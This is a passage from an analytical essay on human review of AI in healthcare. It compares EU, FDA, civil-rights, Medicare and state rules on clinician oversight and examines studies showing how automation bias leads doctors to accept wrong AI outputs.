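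A reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still not resist it. Almost all of these duties fall on the provider, and Article 14 does not require the radiologist herself to look at a film twice. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the split of duties between providers and deployers (here, the hospitals) asymmetric. Under Article 26, a hospital must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

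Article 14 covers errors best, since "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" describes them fairly well. The power to disregard an output in a particular situation suits cases where the output is a poor fit for the patient. The only bias the article mentions is automation bias. It covers bias against groups of patients only as a risk to their fundamental rights, and Article 10 makes the provider responsible for looking for that bias in the data. The radiologist is a backstop for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on data governance and accuracy, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes.

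Article 14 prescribes how to carry out a review only for remote biometric identification, not for other uses such as cancer diagnosis. It requires two competent people to separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

None of this binds the makers of medical devices yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that the start date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sets health insurance premiums, from 2 December 2027. Companies can generally keep selling a model that was already on the market by its start date if they don't significantly change the design.

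Article 14 may also apply to fewer medical systems than it seems to. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it can then limit the Act's requirements for those products, including human oversight. The technical standards that would spell out the requirements are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

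The same amendment weakened a duty that already applies. Hospitals used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they have to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The change matters particularly for bias, since most of the clinicians in Jabbour's study hadn't known that AI could be biased by demographics.

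### Software that the FDA leaves to clinicians

In the US, a clinician's ability to check an output helps determine whether the FDA regulates the software at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
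2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decision or makes recommendations to one.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

An AI system that reads X-rays fails the first criterion, no matter how clearly its maker explains the system. The fourth criterion matters a lot for a tool that recommends drugs from the patient's chart.

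The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month, describes the information clinicians should get. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that follows it has a good case that its product isn't a device. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm and what inputs it needs. The developer should describe the data in enough detail for a clinician to judge whether they represent her patients, including by sex and ethnicity. It should also report how the algorithm performed, so that she can spot groups in which it is untested or performs inconsistently. For each patient, the software should also flag missing or unexpected data.

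The guidance therefore deals with error, bias and poor fit, and treats all three as things a well-informed clinician can judge. This is reasonable for missing data, because a doctor who sees on the screen that the software had no kidney results can look them up. Bias is harder to judge. Suppose developers disclose on the label that they tested a risk score on very few Native American patients. A doctor with a Native American patient then knows to be careful, but not whether the patient's score is too high or too low, or by how much.

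The FDA warns of automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice or fail to act because no alert prompted them, and says urgency makes both errors more likely. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for its advice. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to regulate a tool that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. If the same tool predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would treat it as a device. A sepsis alert that a nurse is expected to act on at once would presumably count as a device too.

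This seems to me the most realistic idea in any of these rules, since a qualified person can be present and still be unable to check. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

Software normally has to offer the clinician options. Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives only one, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of the guidance's examples, the software recommends a specific antibiotic. In another, it drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that takes account of the patient's preferences, much as McDougall wanted, and the FDA expects a clinician to review, revise and finalize the plan.

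The fourth criterion concerns what the software is for and doesn't require any clinician to review its output. A product can therefore escape the FDA's scrutiny because a doctor could check it, then be used in a hospital where the doctors are too busy to do so. In Jabbour's study, showing clinicians heatmaps of part of the basis for a biased prediction did little to restore their accuracy. Heatmaps are poor explanations, and the FDA asks for much more, but the result is a reason for caution about treating a visible basis as a safeguard in itself.

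### Discrimination through decision support tools

The American rule that deals most directly with bias is 45 CFR 92.210, a regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It bars hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term includes paper flowcharts as well as AI.

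The regulation also requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, suggests some ways to do this. A hospital could ask vendors what variables their products use, audit the tools in practice, or let staff override and report decisions that look discriminatory, with "human in the loop" review by a qualified professional. Review is one of several options, so a hospital could leave it out.

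It makes sense to give the hospital this duty, because it can audit by group and the doctor can't. For the old kidney equation, the letter suggests that a hospital switch to the version without race. For pulse oximeters, it suggests training staff to look at other signs of respiratory distress as well as the reading. In that case, the hospital learns about the bias from research and then tells the reviewer how to respond.

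The two duties leave a large gap, though, because they apply only to tools whose inputs include race, sex or other protected traits. Optum's cost model didn't use race, so a hospital could have checked its list of variables, found none of these traits, and had no further duty to look. Only the general ban on discrimination would have applied. A pulse oximeter doesn't take race as an input either, so the letter's own example doesn't strictly fit the wording of the rule.

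The ban took effect in July 2024 and the two duties on May 1, 2025. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the federal code, still listed both duties in July 2026. A federal court has voided parts of the Section 1557 rule that concern gender identity, but HHS (2026) told hospitals in June that the core protections remain in effect.

A July 2026 change may matter more. HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, the civil rights law that bars race discrimination in federally funded programs. Disparate impact means that a policy harms one group more than another, intentionally or not. HHS will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* stresses that the change applies only to Title VI, so it leaves 92.210 unchanged. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title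 VI, and a hospital could argue that the narrower reading should apply to Section 1557 too.

Algorithmic bias is usually unintentional. Nobody at Optum seems to have meant to rank Black patients lower, so a regulator who looks only for intent would probably not object to a model like Optum's. The previous administration issued the 2025 letter in its last days, and the current one may enforce the same words quite differently.

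### Insurance denials and the individual patient

The rules on poor fit come mostly from insurance. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to standard Medicare, pay for a stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation center only while they consider it medically necessary. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need such care by comparing them with about six million past patients. It comes from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's Optum bought in 2020.

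In November 2023, families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. One patient, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy although his doctors thought he needed more, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died the following year. A similar suit against Humana, which also used nH Predict, followed in December.

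The families accuse the company of letting the prediction override the doctors. The news site STAT had reported that managers told naviHealth's staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If that applied to each patient, staff would have a margin of about four hours on a predicted stay of 17 days.

Even a perfect prediction can't justify such a target. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that half of all patients like this one are ready to go home by day 17. An insurer that stops paying on day 17 then cuts off the other half too early. The prediction is accurate for the group, so the failure is poor fit rather than error. Someone has to find out which half the patient is in, and a nurse could do that by watching him try to climb the stairs.

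UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to what care a patient may need, and says the company's decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, a figure many news reports repeated. That is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and by the complaint's own estimate only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, which would mean about two appeals for every 1,000 denials. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 998 denials could be much lower, or not much lower if the sickest patients are too ill to appeal. A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but that doesn't show how much of the rise was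 due to nH Predict.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could consider whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether each denial was medically right. The ruling did not decide whether the algorithm had replaced the doctors.

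Since January 2024, tighter Medicare rules have required Medicare Advantage plans to consider the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is necessary (42 CFR 422.101). Before a plan denies care on medical grounds, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the case. In a February 2024 memo, Medicare told plans that they may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but may not end care based on that prediction alone and must look at the patient's condition at that point.

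California went further with SB 1120, which since January 2025 has barred an insurer's algorithm from acting to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make those decisions, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The algorithm may not rely solely on data about groups, and it may not discriminate. The insurer must also review the algorithm's performance periodically to keep it accurate.

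SB 1120 therefore names three of the four failures and makes the reviewer responsible for catching poor fit in particular. The law probably wouldn't have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, since federal law generally overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage plans.

### Reviews that take seconds

A rule that only a physician may deny a claim doesn't guarantee that the physician reads the patient's file. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, which compares each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as reasons for it. When the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches without opening the files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

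Cigna responded that PxDx is a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it applies to bills for care the patient has already received, so nobody goes without treatment because of it. Both points are fair, though the patient may still face an unexpected bill. It may even be reasonable to let software decide on a cheap test with a clear list of accepted reasons, but then the doctor's signature adds nothing and misleads the patient into thinking a doctor considered the case. A lawsuit over PxDx followed, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of it to proceed.

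Nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a review like this would break SB 1120 wherever the law applies. The reporters learned the review times from internal Cigna documents, but a patient would find the violation hard to prove because the denial letter shows only a doctor's name.

Arizona's HB 2175 comes closer to describing what the doctor has to do. Since July 2026, it has required an insurer's medical director to review each denial on grounds of medical necessity individually, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This rules out signing off on denials in batches, but a doctor could still glance at each file and agree with the software every time.

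### Messages, records and therapy

California's AB 3030, also in force since January 2025, covers messages that generative AI writes to patients about their health. Each message must include instructions for reaching a human and a notice that AI generated it. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed.

The exemption makes sense if review turns the message into the provider's own. But the law doesn't define what it means to review a message, and hospitals have a reason to prefer the exemption, since patients in the Duke study were slightly less satisfied when a note named AI as the author. The exemption also removes the requirement to tell patients how to reach a human. If a doctor skims the draft and sends it, the man with cirrhosis may get no notice and no phone number, though the law would have entitled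 him to both if nobody had read it.

Other states require review in their rules on records and therapy. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI to help with diagnosis if they tell the patient and review every record the AI creates according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. The rule is mainly meant to catch errors. It makes the doctor responsible for finding wrongly expanded abbreviations and missing allergies in an AI-written note, but doesn't specify how to look for them.

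Illinois restricted AI in therapy in August 2025. A licensed therapist there may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically or make therapeutic decisions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Nevada passed a similar law the same year. It bars AI from providing mental health care and requires providers who use AI for paperwork to check its output for accuracy.

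The Illinois ban on therapeutic conversation by chatbots resembles the strong form of the dignitary argument, since it applies however well the chatbot performs. It protects people from some unkind replies, such as one that sympathizes with someone for having passed away. But it sets no standard of kindness, so it would also keep clients from a chatbot that responds better than a tired therapist would.

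### What the rules leave out

The table sorts the main rules by which of the four kinds of failure they cover. Some entries depend on interpretation, because lawmakers did not have these categories in mind.

| Rule | Error | Bias | Poor fit | Unkindness | How to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (medical devices from August 2028) | Yes | Only as a risk to fundamental rights | Power to disregard an output in a particular case | Only as a risk to fundamental rights | Not specified for medicine |
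| FDA guidance | Yes | Yes, through data on subgroups | Yes, through missing patient data | No | Lists what to show the clinician |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | No | Yes | No | No | Review is optional |
| Medicare Advantage rules | No | In general anti-discrimination rules | Yes | No | Relevant expertise; history and notes |
| California SB 1120 | Yes, through checks on the tool | Yes | Yes | No | Competent professional; history and circumstances |
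| California AB 3030 | No | No | No | No | "Read and reviewed" |
| Texas SB 1188 | By implication | No | No | No | Medical board's record standards |
| Illinois therapy law | No | No | No | No | "Review and approval" |

None of these rules mentions unkindness. The closest European provision is the protection of fundamental rights, which include human dignity, and someone could argue that a demeaning message puts dignity at risk. SB 1120 has a general clause against harming the patient, which a lawyer might stretch to cover a cruel denial letter. But a reviewer would not learn from these texts that she should remove the word "alcoholic" from a draft.

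There are decent reasons not to make kindness a legal duty. A regulator can ask whether a reviewer opened the chart, but an enforceable rule about tone is much harder to write. A duty to be kind might also lead cautious hospitals to leave out bad news. Still, a law could require hospitals to ask patients how they want to receive serious results, or extend AB 3030's requirement for contact instructions to all AI-drafted messages, including those a human has reviewed.

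The law relies on the reviewer most directly to catch poor fit, which is also the failure she has the best chance of catching, because she can look at one patient's records and ask questions. Section 92.210 sensibly gives the work of addressing bias to the institution, while the FDA's guidance leaves the individual clinician more of it than she can do. The Texas and Illinois laws require someone to review AI text but don't specify what to look for. AB 3030 waives its notice requirement if the text is reviewed, but it doesn't describe that review either.

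The rules cover who the reviewer should be in much more detail than how she should work. They call for a license, relevant expertise or authority, and sometimes list records to consider. None in the table sets a minimum time per case, limits the number of cases per day, or requires anyone to measure how many mistakes reviewers miss. A hospital could comply while its clinicians approved nearly everything, particularly if they worried about being sued for departing from the software.

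## Why clinicians accept outputs they could have rejected

The third premise of human review is that a reviewer who has the evidence against an output will act on it. This can fail even when the reviewer is skilled. For example, a radiologist may be able to see a tumor on a mammogram and still call the scan normal because the software classified it as normal. Researchers have tested the premise by giving doctors wrong advice, supposedly from an AI system, along with the evidence they needed to reject it.

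Accepting an output that should have been rejected is a form of automation bias, which also includes failing to look because no alert went off. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation and later found it in clinical decision support. The problem may not be limited to advice from machines. The review cites an experiment in which wrong advice impaired physicians' diagnoses about as much when it was attributed to a human expert as when it was attributed to AI.

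### Why people go along with a machine

A good record is a sensible reason to trust software. Suppose a doctor classifies 75% of heart recordings correctly, the software classifies 96% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The software is right and she is wrong in 24% of cases (0.96 × 0.25), while she is right and the software is wrong in 3% (0.04 × 0.75). When they disagree, the software is right eight times out of nine, so it makes sense for her to accept its answer.

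If a fault cuts the software's accuracy to 50%, she will be right in three out of four disagreements, and her habit of deferring to the software will make her less accurate than she would be alone. She can't tell from a single recording that the fault has occurred.

Another reason is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her later judgment toward it. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before she opens the X-ray may look for signs of pneumonia and stop at the first possible one.

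Checking also takes time, and most checks find no error. If a proper check takes three minutes and one output in 100 is wrong, a reviewer spends five hours checking for each mistake she could catch. AHRQ points out the irony that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' workload, but clinicians may have to check less carefully to get that benefit.

LLMs add fluent explanations to their answers, which can make a wrong answer sound well considered. An interviewee in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) calls the mental effort of disagreeing with such a system "considerable, especially in a busy shift". Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

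### Mammograms with planted mistakes

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the breast looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. They made the first ten correct so that the system would seem reliable, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

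| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with wrong AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the breast looked.

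These figures overstate how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, and the correct ones may have helped. A fairer comparison is with the same doctors reading the same scans without any suggestions.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had too few readings to conclude that experts are immune, especially since Dratsch's experts were also affected.

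A missing alert can mislead a reader too. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of those cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. So some of them probably never weighed the evidence against the AI's answer, because they hardly looked at it. The researchers had deliberately included many AI mistakes in the test set, and ten readers is a small sample.

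### Heart-sound software that gradually failed

Software that works well can stop doing so after a change in equipment or patients. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the software had been 96% accurate in testing, but rigged its answers to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

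Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The software was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer, 42% of the total, matched the software's. Participants would have made some of these mistakes without the software.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the software's answer. These first answers didn't become significantly less accurate, so the recordings weren't getting much harder. But in the last three blocks, the participants' answers with the software were less accurate than these unaided answers. Some people must have written down the right answer and then changed it.

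The participants seem to have doubted themselves sooner than they doubted the software. Their confidence in their own first answers had dropped by the third block, but their trust in the software did not fall significantly until the fourth. Afterward, 12.5% mentioned on their own that the software had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

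Schlicker and colleagues found that professional experience had no effect, but nearly half of their participants had none. The last block combined two faults, wrong answers and mismatched pictures, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop in accuracy. Participants also had no patient to examine, and a doctor who could see that someone was breathless might have trusted what she heard more.

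### Doctors who kept to a label despite their patients' outcomes

A doctor who treats many patients also gets evidence from seeing who recovers. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would use this evidence to correct a false AI classification. They analyzed data from 223 people, recruited online, who said they were physicians, in two experiments.

Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labeled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half of them less sensitive. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it.

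| | Given the drug: "highly sensitive" | Given the drug: "less sensitive" | Rated effectiveness: "highly sensitive" | Rated effectiveness: "less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the doctors' own choices made the false label look true. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered (0.89 × 70% plus 0.11 × 20%), compared with about 48% of the others. The gap arose only because the second group got the drug less often. To see this, a doctor had to compare just the treated patients in each group, who recovered at the same rate of 70%.

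The AI accounts for only part of the doctors' error in the second experiment. People often believe that a useless treatment works when most patients would get better anyway, and these doctors overrated the drug even for patients with the discouraging label. The label's effect is the difference of about 20 points between the two ratings.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may have been reasonable, since the doctors knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the classification was experimental. But this justifies their treatment decisions more than their ratings, because by the end they had seen 60 outcomes and still rated the drug as more effective for the patients with the favorable label. Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the study, so medical training seems to offer little protection. The doctors' attitudes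 toward AI made no significant difference either.

### Planted errors and real ones

All of these experiments included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. The radiologists in Dratsch's study got wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms, and the heart-sound software was wrong about half of the 40 recordings. If good software is wrong about 2% of scans, a reviewer who accepts most of its mistakes will still reach the right answer nearly every time, and the correct suggestions may help her more than the wrong ones hurt.

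It is less clear whether a reviewer would catch a larger or smaller share of errors when they are rare. Participants in these studies had plenty of chances to learn that the system was unreliable, and mostly didn't. A radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion a week has much less reason to be on her guard, and she is likely to be more tired than a volunteer in a quiet room. But real errors may be easier to spot than the ones researchers choose to plant. She also has the patient's history and colleagues to ask, and she knows the patient could be harmed if she is careless.

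### Training

Hospitals often respond to automation bias by teaching staff about it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

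Reviewers scored each physician's list of possible diagnoses, use of evidence and choice of next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Only half of the cases had errors and not every physician read the advice, so these averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on a physician who read it.

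As Sánchez notes, every participant in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps, though it is often cited as evidence that training fails. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or 30. The result does mean that a hospital can't assume its staff are safe because they have taken a course. Training might still help with bias against groups of patients, which many clinicians don't know to look for.

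### Explanations

If the software explains its answer, the reviewer can in principle check the reasoning. The explanatory heatmaps in Jabbour's study made little difference, but written explanations from an LLM give the reviewer much more to check, and one large experiment found that they can help.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis.

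Radiologists with the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis alone. Neither of the other two formats was significantly better than no AI.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the LLM's errors, but their other results make this doubtful. GPT-4's diagnoses were correct in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it used the single-diagnosis format, so the radiologists were getting better advice as well as more explanation. The step-by-step format kept an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the LLM was right, but it had no significant advantage in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

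The radiologists' behavior when GPT-4 was wrong is the most direct test. Those with the step-by-step account gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. For those with a single diagnosis, the figure was 25% or 31%, depending on whether the brief explanation was itself correct. So the longer explanation doesn't seem to have made wrong advice easier to reject. (It was wrong in only four of the 20 cases, and a radiologist could have arrived at the same mistake alone.)

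The list of five diagnoses had the worst results. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. This is surprising, because doctors draw up such lists to avoid settling on one answer too soon. A ready-made list may have made the radiologists feel that someone had already considered the alternatives.

### Forming one's own view first

A hospital could hide the software's answer until the doctor has recorded her own. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing, and it should prevent anchoring because she makes up her mind before seeing the software's answer.

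Having participants answer before they saw the software's answer didn't help in the heart-sound study. In the last block, participants who had answered first got 52% right, and those who saw the software's answer first got 65%. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. It would be odd if forming a view made people worse at defending it, and the difference may not recur in other studies. But the result is a setback for the remedy, because anchoring can't explain why someone abandons an answer she has already given. The software's stated accuracy can explain it, since the researchers had told participants that the software was 96% accurate, and anyone who believed this should have changed her answer when the software disagreed.

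There are still reasons to have doctors decide first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may preserve their diagnostic skills, though it takes longer. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centers adopted AI and 22.4% afterward. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so something else may explain the drop. Recording doctors' answers before and after they see the software's also lets a hospital count how often they give up a correct one.

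### Telling the doctor which answers to doubt

A general warning does not help a doctor tell a good answer from a bad one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a more specific warning with 72 AI-trained physicians. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors, much as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

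Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. The rating was an average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, though the remedy partly replaces the doctor's judgment with a second opinion from software. The researchers planted the errors, so other LLMs may have recognized them easily. If LLMs share a misconception, all three could give a green light to a real mistake, and the doctor would have even more reason to accept it. The trial also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure.

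Dratsch made similar suggestions to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography study. Software could show the probability of each output, and users could learn how the system produces its outputs. Dratsch also thinks it helps if users feel accountable for their own decisions.

### Time and authority

A reviewer also needs time to disagree. According to AHRQ, automation bias is particularly likely under time pressure or a high workload. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, however, flawed advice misled physicians even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, far more than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on a claim.

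The remedies take time as well. Suppose a radiologist spends four minutes reading a scan before she sees the AI's answer, and another minute reconsidering it afterward. She takes 25% longer than she would without AI. A hospital that bought the software to get through more scans is unlikely to accept that, so it may tell her to start with the AI's answer.

A clinician may also lack the standing to refuse. Vinas and colleagues note that most physicians learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. This is usually good for patients, because a protocol rests on more evidence than one doctor has seen. But if the hospital has built the software into its protocol, a doctor may have to explain to a superior why she rejected an output, but not why she accepted one. The 1% target reported at naviHealth would put more direct pressure on staff, even if they could see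 that a patient wasn't ready to go home.

### Being sued for disagreeing with the software

Doctors who overrule AI also have to consider what a jury would think. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, whose main study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and varied what the participants learned about AI. The brain bleed results below combine figures from Bettelheim and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

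| What the jurors heard | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so the AI's answer alone changed how people judged it.

Given these figures, a radiologist has a reason to accept an AI's flag on a scan even if she thinks the flag is wrong. If she dismisses it and turns out to be mistaken, she is more likely to lose in court than if there had been no AI. If she orders another scan, the patient bears the worry and someone else usually pays for it. Bernstein fears this will lead to more "defensive medicine", though Sánchez calls the idea that AI increases defensive testing an untested hypothesis.

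Fear of lawsuits puts much weaker pressure on radiologists to agree with the AI when it marks a scan as clear. A radiologist who overrules it and reports a bleed won't be sued for missing one. This fear therefore better explains why doctors would accept false alarms than why Britain's screening readers missed cancers that the AI had also missed.

Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew that AI makes mistakes. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Measuring its software's error rate may therefore help a hospital defend its doctors in court as well as protect its patients.

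The order of reading also mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later study by the same group, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed that the AI flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, following the AI's flag. This fell to 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that Bernstein and colleagues argue that reading twice should, in theory, also reduce anchoring and automation bias. The heart-sound study suggests otherwise, so a hospital that adopts the practice might reduce its doctors' legal risk without improving their diagnoses.

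A mock juror reads a short summary and answers alone, whereas a real jury hears experts and deliberates. But another research group has found similar results. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 1,202 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient with ovarian cancer had come to harm. The doctor had given either a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and had either followed or rejected the AI's recommendation. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

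| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised a doctor's rating by 0.42 points for either dose. The penalty for disagreeing was modest, and a doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice still got a favorable rating. Tacconelli and colleagues instead emphasize that when the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, people rated doctors about the same whether they accepted or rejected it. A sample of 248 German physicians also judged it less reasonable to reject a standard recommendation than to accept one, which matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

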